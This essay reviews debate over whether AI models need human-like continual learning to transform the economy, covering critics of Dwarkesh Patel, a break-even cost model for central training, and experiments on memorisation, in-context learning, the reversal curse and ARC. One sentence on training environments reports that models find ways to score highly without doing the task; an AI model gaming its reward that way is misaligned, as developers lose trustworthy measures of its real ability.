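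He sees the same problem in robotics. People quickly learn to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. But robots that control themselves learn so slowly that companies go into a thousand homes to record how to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Patel also argues that paying to teach models Excel now is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He therefore finds it odd that some people who expect human-like learners within a few years are enthusiastic about the current scale of reinforcement learning. Some of them reply that the training is meant to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel answers that developers are also paying to teach models to make PowerPoint slides, which an AI researcher doesn't need to do.

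The spending seems weak evidence about what developers believe. A company that expected human-like learners in three years could still make money from a model that uses Excel well this year. A billion dollars is also small compared with the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility of meta-learning, in which practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn in new ones. The training would then be worth buying even if nobody needed the particular skills.

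### Four replies

An obvious objection to Patel is that developers pay for slow training only once and can then copy the skill to every user, whereas firms have to train each new employee from scratch. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

His conclusion depends on four premises: that notes and summaries cannot replace learning on the job, that training in advance is too laborious to replace it, that most valuable work requires either such learning or such training, and that developers will not solve the problem within a few years. His critics dispute different premises.

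Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In his view, nobody had yet given a model all the relevant material about a job in a form it could use. Everything he had published in his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which some models could take as input in 2025. He expected that with more material, better retrieval and stronger reasoning, the result would look the same as continual learning, perhaps by 2027. He also denies that AI has to do human-like labour, and compares that demand to insisting that an aeroplane should be more like a bird.

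Patel has since taken this possibility more seriously. In a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he noted that new employees often bring their firms no net benefit for six months, and asked whether those six months could fit into a model's input. A rough calculation suggests that this is not absurd. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 9 million words over 125 working days, or about 12 million tokens. Lambert mentions models that could already accept more than a million tokens. But much of what a biologist learns in six months comes from seeing and handling things, and a model may not make good use of all the material that fits into its input.

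Some evidence on that comes from C3 AI, a software company whose internal programming system does not appear in public data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that leading models passed 11 per cent of the company's coding tests when they could only look things up. With tools and the ability to work in several steps, they passed about 60 per cent, but took roughly two minutes per response. C3 AI published the figures to explain why it trains its own models, so it had some reason to emphasise the failures. Even so, the improvement supports Lambert's view that the surrounding system matters a great deal, while the models' failure on the other 40 per cent or so suggests that having the information is not enough.

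In a comment on Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, denied that reinforcement learning differs in kind from the way people learn at work. In his view, people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same using its own judgement or a colleague's comments. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but he regarded these as differences of degree and thought models were improving at both. He also thought that something other than learning, such as getting confused halfway through, was holding models back in most useful tasks.

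Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, including the claim that mass automation of office work would need further progress, but he disagreed about the order of events. He expected AI to automate AI research before any model learns as efficiently as the best people, because developers can make up for slow learning with huge amounts of practice. He supported this by comparing computing power. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10^27 FLOP soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, and used the same amount of computation per experience, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. If he is right, human-like learning would be sufficient for transformative AI but not necessary.

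A difference of degree can still be a serious obstacle. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's article for a Chinese financial news site, reports on a 2026 discussion between Patel and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten. O'Neill said that models trained to imitate good answers begin to lose older abilities after some hundreds of small updates for a single firm and task. Updates from reinforcement learning change the weights much less, which protects older abilities but also limits how much new knowledge the updates can add. He described a better outcome at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. It tests a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. Cursor can pool experience from all its customers, which isn't possible for a model that serves one laboratory.

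Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had objected to Cotra's original argument, rejects the premise about timing. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's estimate. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up the research needed to solve the problem. Replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he suggested that the 5 to 15 years of work remaining at the current pace might take only one to three. In that essay, Patel had found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers had failed to solve for decades. Kokotajlo answered that AI only has to speed up ordinary research.

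Patel seems to have moved in his direction. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, though he still thought models were less productive because of the learning abilities they lacked (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

Kokotajlo also denies that an individual model has to learn quickly. He pictures tens of thousands of copies with a shared system that identifies their weaknesses, builds environments for practising those skills and updates every copy. This collective might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn sooner. With 10,000 copies gathering data at once, it would take a tenth of the time a person takes. If only five copies were doing a particular job, it would take 200 times as long as a person. He acknowledges a similar limit, since nobody can learn to win a war by sending a thousand copies into a thousand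 different wars. The limit also applies to learning the habits of one laboratory.

Patel expects something similar to happen eventually, and thinks its effect could be enormous, because copies could pool what they learn in every job in the economy. But he also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others hadn't.

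In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz denies both that AI needs continual learning to be transformative and that training in advance is too laborious. He argues that firms could reorganise their work around what models do well, instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a job designed for a person. In response to several of Patel's complaints, he suggests that Patel could give the model a collection of his own edits, and that a programmer could write the reason for an improvement into the code, where the model would see it. Doing someone's taxes takes hours, but a developer can break the work into easily checked steps, which would shorten the effective horizon in Cotra's sense.

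He adds that training people is very expensive too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a subsidised residency, and in many other jobs a new employee loses the firm money for years. Firms had not spent nearly this much on teaching a model one job, partly because a better model would soon come out. Mowshowitz notes that "transformational" has no agreed definition, and he probably has in mind something less than a tenfold increase in growth, so his first objection may contradict Patel less than it seems to. His second objection does contradict Patel, but it depends on numbers that neither of them gives.

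### An illustrative model of the costs

Suppose that training a model centrally in some skill costs T, and that n users need the skill, where each user is a post that a person would otherwise fill. Teaching one person costs h. Central training is cheaper when

T / n < h, or equivalently n > T / h.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is $1 million and h is $20,000. The two methods then cost the same at 50 users. Central training costs $200 per user with 5,000 users and $200,000 per user with five. The model leaves out wages and running costs and assumes that both learners end up equally good.

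A figure of $1 million for T is at least plausible. Barber and Denain report an estimate, from the environment company Mechanize, that developers use about $2,400 of computation on each task in training. One imitation website at $20,000, with 300 tasks at $1,000 each and the computation to train on them, would come to

$20,000 + 300 × $1,000 + 300 × $2,400 = $1.04 million.

Central training is hardest to justify for skills that few people use. If three people in the biologist's laboratory need to recognise macrophages on its slides, and each can learn this from a colleague in an afternoon at a cost of $200, central training would have to cost less than $600 to be cheaper. That might not pay for a single training task. But this comparison depends on how narrowly the skill is defined. Thousands of laboratories need to recognise macrophages, and only the way of preparing the slides is peculiar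 to this one. A developer could train one model on slides from hundreds of laboratories and hope that it also works on slides from a new one. Patel's argument is strongest if most of the difficulty comes from what is peculiar to each laboratory.

Some skills are common but still need adjusting to each user. If that adjustment costs c per user, central training is cheaper only when T/n + c < h. With c at $15,000, the break-even rises from 50 users to 200. If c is as large as h, central training is never cheaper, however many users there are. The disagreement between Patel and Lambert is perhaps clearest when put in terms of the size of c, which Lambert expects to be small once a model is supplied with the right documents.

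Yearly changes to a skill affect the break-even less than one might expect, because people have to keep up as well. Suppose a skill stays in use for five years and changes after each of the first four. If each update costs a tenth of the original training, for people and for the model, the break-even stays at 50 users. It rises only if people can adjust cheaply but the model has to be retrained from scratch each time. Central training then costs $5 million over the five years and teaching one person costs $28,000, so central training needs 179 users to break even. Staff turnover lowers the break-even, because the firm has to teach each replacement from the beginning. If every post changes hands once in the five years, it drops to 109.

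| Assumption | Central cost | Saving per user | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $1 million | $20,000 | 50 users |
| Fitting to each firm costs $15,000 | $1 million | $5,000 | 200 users |
| Yearly changes, full retraining for the model only | $5 million | $28,000 | 179 users |
| Yearly changes, cheap updates for both | $1.4 million | $28,000 | 50 users |
| Free environments and tasks, same computation | $720,000 | $20,000 | 36 users |
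| Everything 100 times cheaper | $10,000 | $20,000 | 1 user |

The cost of environments is already falling quickly because AI can build them. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that produced a thousand environments, because it is hard for people to make them in large numbers. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), AI built practice versions of apps for 1,118 tasks for $302.12, or less than 30 cents per task. Environments in *EnvScaler* (2026) cost about $1 each, and each scenario within them cost 6 cents. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives $2.90 to $11.80 per environment across four kinds of work, with overheads such as computing delays and checking included.

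These sums are tiny compared with $20,000 for a website, but the products are not equivalent. About 17 per cent of the *GUI-GENESIS* environments failed the system's own check, and the researchers kept the last version of each anyway. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitation websites are too buggy to be useful. Models also find ways to score highly without doing the task, and stopping them takes many rounds of revision. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), checking and repair averaged 18 minutes per environment, and models trained on the repaired versions did better on separate tests than those trained on the raw ones.

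In the example above, even perfect, free environments would reduce T by only about 30 per cent, because most of the money goes on computation. Training would be worthwhile for a single user only if computation also became much cheaper or the model learned from fewer attempts.

AI also cannot easily remove the need for an expert's time. Someone who knows the laboratory's slides has to say which dots are macrophages, whether she is teaching a colleague or a model. Suppose that expert time is the only cost, and that the model needs r times as many examples as a person. Central training then takes r times as much expert time as teaching one person, so it saves time only if the skill has more than r users. If the model needs a thousand times as much data, as Kokotajlo guesses, the skill would need more than a thousand users. Where a computer can mark the work by itself, as it often can in programming,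 this limit disappears.

So the outcome depends mainly on how much working time goes into skills that few people share and only people can assess, and less on the cost of environments. Growth does not strictly require automating whole jobs, though Patel may be right that nobody can do that with a fixed set of skills. If central training covered 90 per cent of the time in every job, one person could do the remaining tenth of ten jobs. Output per worker would rise tenfold, which over ten years is growth of about 26 per cent a year, somewhat short of ten times the present rate. At 75 per cent, output would rise fourfold, or about 15 per cent a year. Both figures are generous, because they hold only if people can hand over the shared work cleanly and if materials, machines and demand keep up. Growth would also slow again after ten years unless AI kept finding new things to do. Nobody in this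 exchange has measured how much working time central training could cover.

### Speed of learning without generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Patel that learning is what matters, but they don't think a useful system has to be general. Their group, which includes the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, wants researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system picks up new skills, because no list of skills to test would ever be complete.

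Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little of any of these. This disagreement hardly affects the economic question, because people can already do the work they are now paid for.

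The paper's case for specialisation starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and each does well on the problems it suits. The paper adds that training on many tasks at once can make a model worse at each, if the tasks compete for room in the network. The theorem covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern at all, so it gives only limited support for specialising in real jobs, which have a lot in common, such as reading and arithmetic. The paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure. It also counts large models that send different questions to different internal parts as specialised, so its argument does not rule out a single product that does many jobs.

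The paper's best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It succeeded because its developers concentrated on one scientific problem. It also fits the case against Patel rather well, because they taught it a single skill in advance and a great many biologists could then use it. In the cost model, T was large but n was larger.

Specialised systems become expensive when an economy needs many of them. At $1 million per skill, the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed would pay for a thousand skills, and reading the macrophage slides would probably not be among them. Relying on specialised systems across the whole economy therefore makes sense only if adapting a system to a new speciality is cheap, and the proposed measurements of learning speed could help show whether it is.

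Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that current language models are the way to get there, partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, its chance of completing k steps without an error is (1 − e)^k. At one error per thousand steps, its chance of completing 5,000 steps without an error is 0.7 per cent. But the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, and models that finish 12-hour programming tasks must correct many.

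Speed of learning also differs from sample efficiency, since a program that learns little from each game can still learn quickly by playing millions of them overnight. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome such practice, and by their measure Kokotajlo's collective might count as a very fast learner. They do not settle whether to measure speed in hours, examples or money. Hours may be the right measure for programming. In the biologist's laboratory, her time is scarce, so a system that needs ten thousand labelled dots is a slow learner there even if it processes them in a second.

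## Experiments on what models memorise and how they adapt

How many labelled examples a system needs depends on what it can carry over from earlier training. This is hard to study in commercial models because outsiders rarely know what they were trained on. Researchers therefore train small models on data they fully control, or teach larger models made-up facts.

### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and each string carries 704. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored some of it.

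If a model gives a string probability p, someone with access to the model can encode the string in log₂(1/p) bits. The saving is the amount stored:

stored bits = 704 − log₂(1/p).

A model that guesses at random gives the right string a probability of 2^−704 and has stored none of its 704 bits. If the model raises that probability to one half, it has stored 703 of them.

The models stored small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

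At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of that size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits for each token. Even if good compression reduced ordinary text to 2 bits per token and the model stored nothing else, it could hold only 0.1 per cent of its training data, though that is still something like 100,000 books. This makes it very unlikely that a model stores most of its training text word for word, a possibility the lookup-table calculation left open.

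The estimate extrapolates a long way, since the largest models in the random-string experiment had about 20 million weights. The number of bits stored per weight also depends on what the model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. It also cites an estimate that storing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. Experiments with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78 bits per weight. The lower figures would strengthen the conclusion about word-for-word storage.

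Morris and colleagues then switched from random strings to passages from web pages, with duplicates removed. As the training set approached the model's capacity, predictions of unseen text got worse. Once the training set exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved rapidly. One explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what many passages have in common.

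The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage to see if they would complete it exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every passage they had trained on. With large ones, they completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so the successes came from prediction rather than recall. Commercial models can still recite famous texts because ordinary training data contain many copies of them.

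### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Memorising a single example can be the best way to get new cases right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved this for classification, where a learner has to attach the right label to each case. He counts a label as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on all the data but probably wouldn't if that one example were missing:

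mem(i) = Pr[right on example i, after training on everything] − Pr[right on example i, after training on everything else].

Suppose a program learns to name species from 1,000 labelled photographs. Half of all photographs in the world show one of 500 uncommon species, each appearing in one photograph in a thousand. Another 5 per cent show one of 50,000 very rare species, each appearing in one photograph in a million. The rest show common species. On average, about 184 of the uncommon species and 50 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the 1,000 training photographs.

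Memorising the 184 uncommon species lets the program name an extra 18.4 per cent of new photographs correctly, while memorising the 50 very rare ones adds only 0.005 per cent. But a species that has appeared once could belong to either group, and nothing in the training set shows which. The program therefore has to memorise all 234 to get the large gain, even though memorising most of the very rare ones won't help it.

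Feldman's theorem generalises this:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example it is 0.184 / 234, or about 0.0008. Feldman also considers a more realistic case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15 per cent when there are ten labels.

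He cites evidence from training methods that protect privacy by keeping a network from memorising individual examples. In one comparison, these methods reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent. They also add noise to training, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

The theorem applies only where the other examples do not reveal the label. The accountant's ledger code meets this condition, because she could not have worked it out from the other codes and had to remember it from a single incident. In such cases, learning fast and memorising are the same thing. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

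### From stored tasks to a learning procedure

A model can also memorise whole tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied when a model stops doing this and learns a general method instead. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on numbers instead of text.

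Each task in their experiment is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consists of eight random numbers, x, and a target, y. To get the target, the researchers multiply each number in x by the corresponding number in w, sum the results and add a little random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and has to predict each target from the examples before it. Its weights do not change while it does this, so it can only work out w in context.

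The researchers fixed the number of different training tasks, M, and drew each training sequence from one of them, with new examples every time. They then tested the transformer on tasks not used in training and compared its predictions with those of two ideal procedures. The first, a perfect memoriser, is given the M training tasks and assumes that every new sequence comes from one of them. The second, a perfect learner, uses a standard method called ridge regression and assumes that w could be any list of numbers drawn from the usual bell curve.

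A version with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 4, and the new task is w = 3. The first two examples are x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 6, and they happen to contain no noise. The memoriser weighs each stored task by how well it fits:

weight ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the experiment. The squared errors add up to 5 for w = 4 and to 20 for w = 1, so the weights are in the ratio e^−10 to e^−40. The memoriser is practically certain that w is 4, and for x = 3 it predicts 12. The learner instead computes

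w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 15 / 5.25 ≈ 2.86,

and predicts 8.6. The right answer is 9.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards the learner's. Further training on the same tasks made a transformer more like the memoriser until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, after which it made the transformer more like the learner. Above that threshold, the transformer solved new tasks almost as well as the best possible method.

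This is surprising because gradient descent is meant to reduce error on the training tasks, and the memoriser would have had a slightly lower error on them. Training instead produced a general method that did much better on all other tasks.

Limited storage may be part of the reason, as in the experiments with text. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. But Raventós and colleagues also compared the transformers with a memoriser that stores its training tasks imprecisely, and the transformers still did better on new tasks. So imprecise memory of the training tasks cannot explain the result.

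The threshold number of tasks roughly doubled when the researchers went from eight hidden numbers to 16, and again from 16 to 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. This slow growth is encouraging for developers who hope that practice in many environments will teach a model to learn in new ones. The results also suggest that a thousand more exercises of a familiar kind could make a model worse at unfamiliar ones if it is still below the threshold.

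It is unclear how far the result applies to office work. The new tasks in the experiment differed from the old ones only in their hidden numbers. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, let alone the tasks in a job. But the experiment does show that training on a finite set of tasks can produce a procedure for learning others, without anyone designing or directly rewarding it.

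### Facts in the weights and facts in the input

A user can give a language model a new fact in its input, or a developer can fine-tune the model on that fact, which means training it further and changing its weights. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect, but the model often learns less from it.

The best-known example is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, such as one that named Daphne Barrington and then described her as the director of a certain film. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 versions. GPT-3 learned the facts quite well in the order it was trained on. When the description had come first in training, it named the right person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name had come first, it never named the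 right person from the description, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Changing the training settings, using many more examples and adding other facts that appeared in both orders did not help. The problem also seems to affect real knowledge. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This test is less conclusive because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have taught it to avoid questions about private individuals.

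The same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the input, so the failure is not one of logic. Nor is it a general limit of neural networks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a test of this kind where Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. They argue that trillions of tokens are not enough to remove it otherwise, because most facts are rare. A fact that appears only once appears in only one order. Such rare cases are also the ones that make memorisation necessary in Feldman's theorem.

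Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its input or through fine-tuning and compared the results. When facts about invented celebrities were in its input, the model reversed nearly all of them correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right and did worse than guessing, because it kept choosing wrong names that had appeared as answers in training.

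In a harder test, the researchers replaced the words in real facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". They spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. To answer the questions, the model had to reverse a fact or combine two, such as that gruds are abmes and that abmes are warm-blooded. The model again did better with the articles in its input than after fine-tuning on them, although the gap was smaller and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the articles.

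Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the articles in its input and write out what followed from them, and they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat learning from the input in many of the tests. The method uses more computation but no new outside information, and the researchers compare it to how a person can learn something just by thinking.

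The researchers tested only one model, and the nonsense words may have made the tasks harder than ordinary words would have. They also had to leave out seven-eighths of the articles when using the largest sets as input, because too much text confused the model. Still, the result weakens the claim that a model's notes can't become part of what it has learned. A system could in principle work through each day's notes overnight and train on the conclusions, although it would not gain judgement that nobody had written down.

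### New tasks within minutes

All these experiments give the model its information. The accountant often has to find things out by trying something and seeing what happens. A model taking Cotra's first test, which was to learn a new video game within a few hours, would have to do the same.

DeepMind came fairly close about five months after she proposed the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that learned to solve unfamiliar problems in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task has a goal and rules about objects. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and other objects appear in their place. Some rules are hidden, so the player has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object that the solution needs. The world resets after each trial of 10 to 40 seconds, but AdA remembers the earlier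 trials.

DeepMind trained AdA by meta-learning. Each episode had one to six trials of the same task, so AdA scored well if it used the early trials to find out what worked. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, and an automatic system kept choosing those that were neither too easy nor too hard. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so any further improvement had to come from AdA's memory of the current task.

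AdA improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of 1,000 tasks from outside its training set. The researchers also tested AdA and human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players' over the first few trials, though some players complained that the game lagged. AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training.

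Training on more varied tasks helped here, as it did for Raventós and colleagues. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger agents gained more from the extra variety.

AdA learned quickly only after a great deal of practice. It trained for 100 billion steps and observed the world 7.5 times a second, so if each step was one observation, it played for about 420 years. Cotra's formula gives more than 30,000 years for an agent with AdA's 353 million weights and a typical episode of about a minute and a half. The comparison is rough, partly because AdA began by imitating a smaller agent that had already trained, but it suggests that meta-learning on short tasks can take far less training than she assumed.

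AdA only partly satisfies her test. It adapted in minutes, faster than the hours she allowed, but all its tasks shared the same controls, physics and language for describing goals. Someone who learns chess after years of football faces a much bigger change. The failure with tools also suggests that AdA's training distribution limited its learning method itself.

### As many words as a child hears

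Cotra's second test was for gradient descent alone to do well on language tasks with only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition held every year since 2023, sets an even stricter limit. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) traces the limit to an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so a child would take at least 14 years to hear 100 million. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), ordinary language models typically train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times the competition's upper limit.

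*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the small models that won in the first year beat Llama 2, which was trained on vastly more data, on the organisers' own tests. Many of these tests concern grammar. Each gives the model two nearly identical sentences, only one of them correct, and the model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Other tests have covered common-sense knowledge, the past tenses of invented verbs and keeping track of what is in which box.

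Some of this success came from computation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between an entry's score and the computation used to train it, even though the number of words was the same. Entrants could go over the same text many times, which a child cannot do, so in 2025 the organisers limited training to the equivalent of ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that better methods still helped. The most popular idea was to arrange the text from easy to hard, but the best results came from changing the network's design or what it had to predict. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes a winner in the 10-million-word category that learned by filling in missing words, using a method for choosing which words to hide that changed during training.

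The models did not acquire the ability to learn quickly. For some tests, the organisers looked into replacing fine-tuning with questions in the input, without examples, but they kept fine-tuning because they concluded that so little training data does not produce reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support this ability developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than ten passes over 100 million words provide.

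Cotra's second test therefore has a mixed result too. Gradient descent can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but it has not produced a model from them that can do much else with language. A 14-year-old who has heard the same number of words can also learn the rules of a card game from a short explanation. Current models can often do this as well, but they seem to need trillions of words of training data first. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 competition, which keeps the same two limits and adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

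### Why networks need so much data

Gwern, the essayist who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, reviews the usual explanations for this gap in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and finds none of them satisfactory. He also finds it odd that networks' initial training is so wasteful, since they seem about as efficient as people in narrow comparisons, such as learning from examples in the input.

One explanation is that children get far more data than words alone, because they also see, hear and touch things. A reader of Cotra's *two year update on my personal ai timelines* put a person's sensory input at about a million bits a second, or 10^15 bits in 30 years. Another reader asked how people could then be more efficient than language models. Gwern thinks the raw number means little, since one second of looking at a room is almost the same as the next. He also points out that people born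 deaf or blind often have normal reasoning ability. No 2024 BabyLM entry that combined images with text beat the organisers' baseline, which fits his view but could also mean that nobody has yet found a good way to combine them.

Another possibility is that evolution did much of the training in advance. One of the same readers objected that the genome is tiny compared with the information in the brain's connections. That is a good argument against inherited knowledge but a weaker one against an inherited learning method, which might take very little space to describe.

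Gwern also doubts that choosing what to explore explains why children learn efficiently, since they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. On whether having a body helps, he notes that training on robot data has done nothing for other tasks, whereas language models have helped robots a lot. If the brain had a much better learning rule than gradient descent, he would expect neuroscientists to have found signs of it, but the biologically realistic rules they have proposed do no better and often do worse. This last argument depends on how hard people have looked. Byrnes expects engineers to copy the brain's algorithm, so he would presumably not accept it.

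Another of Cotra's readers explained the difference by the trade-offs that evolution and developers face. An animal can get twice as much experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution would have favoured large brains that learn as much as possible from little data. Developers have been able to get more text easily, so they do best by training a smaller network on more of it. If this is right, models learn inefficiently partly because of that choice, and developers could reduce the inefficiency by using more computation on each example. The second BabyLM competition and the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues both provide some evidence for this.

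Gwern takes this idea to an extreme by proposing to train a network with perhaps 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million words. Ordinarily, such a network would memorise the text. To prevent this, he would repeatedly raise and lower the size of the training steps, so that the network is knocked out of solutions based on memory until it finds one that captures the underlying rules. He compares this to grokking, in which a small network first memorises a set of sums, fails on new ones for a long time and then begins to get them right.

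The other experiments give this proposal mixed support. Morris and colleagues saw generalisation begin when storage ran out, but at 3.6 bits per weight Gwern's network could store more than 3 million bits for every word of its training text. It would never run out, so any generalisation would have to come from the training method. Raventós and colleagues found that extra capacity made their smaller transformers hold on to memorised tasks for longer, but that weight decay, a technique that keeps pushing the weights towards zero, made transformers switch to the general method with fewer tasks, which is roughly the effect Gwern wants.

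Feldman's theorem raises a different difficulty, since a network that memorises little should do badly on rare cases. Gwern accepts that his network would know few facts and score poorly on many current benchmarks. He would teach it the facts after it had learned to generalise. He has not tried any of this, but suggests starting with arithmetic and scoring the networks only on the hardest one in a thousand problems, where memorised answers help least.

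## Tests on tasks the model has not seen before

Gwern wants to score networks on problems where memorised answers are of little use. François Chollet has been designing such problems since 2019, when he worked at Google. That year he published a definition of intelligence under which stored answers don't count, and a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. For several years, people usually cited these puzzles and their successors as evidence that language models cannot cope with novelty. Models now score well on all three versions, and the debate is now about what a good score means.

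### Skill compared with the experience behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could presumably have learned other things the same way. A chess program may play better yet be unable to do anything else, because its developers can give it the skill by writing in their own knowledge of the game or supplying more training data. OpenAI's DOTA program beat some of the best players in the world, but ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of getting access to it.

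He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. The core of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × GD / (P + E) ].

θ is the level of skill the system reaches on a task, and ω is how much that skill matters. The other quantities all refer to the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. P (priors) is the share of that program that the system contains before training. E (experience) is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale. GD (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the program that would still be missing if one combined the system's initial knowledge with the simplest program that fits the training examples. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that a system might go through.

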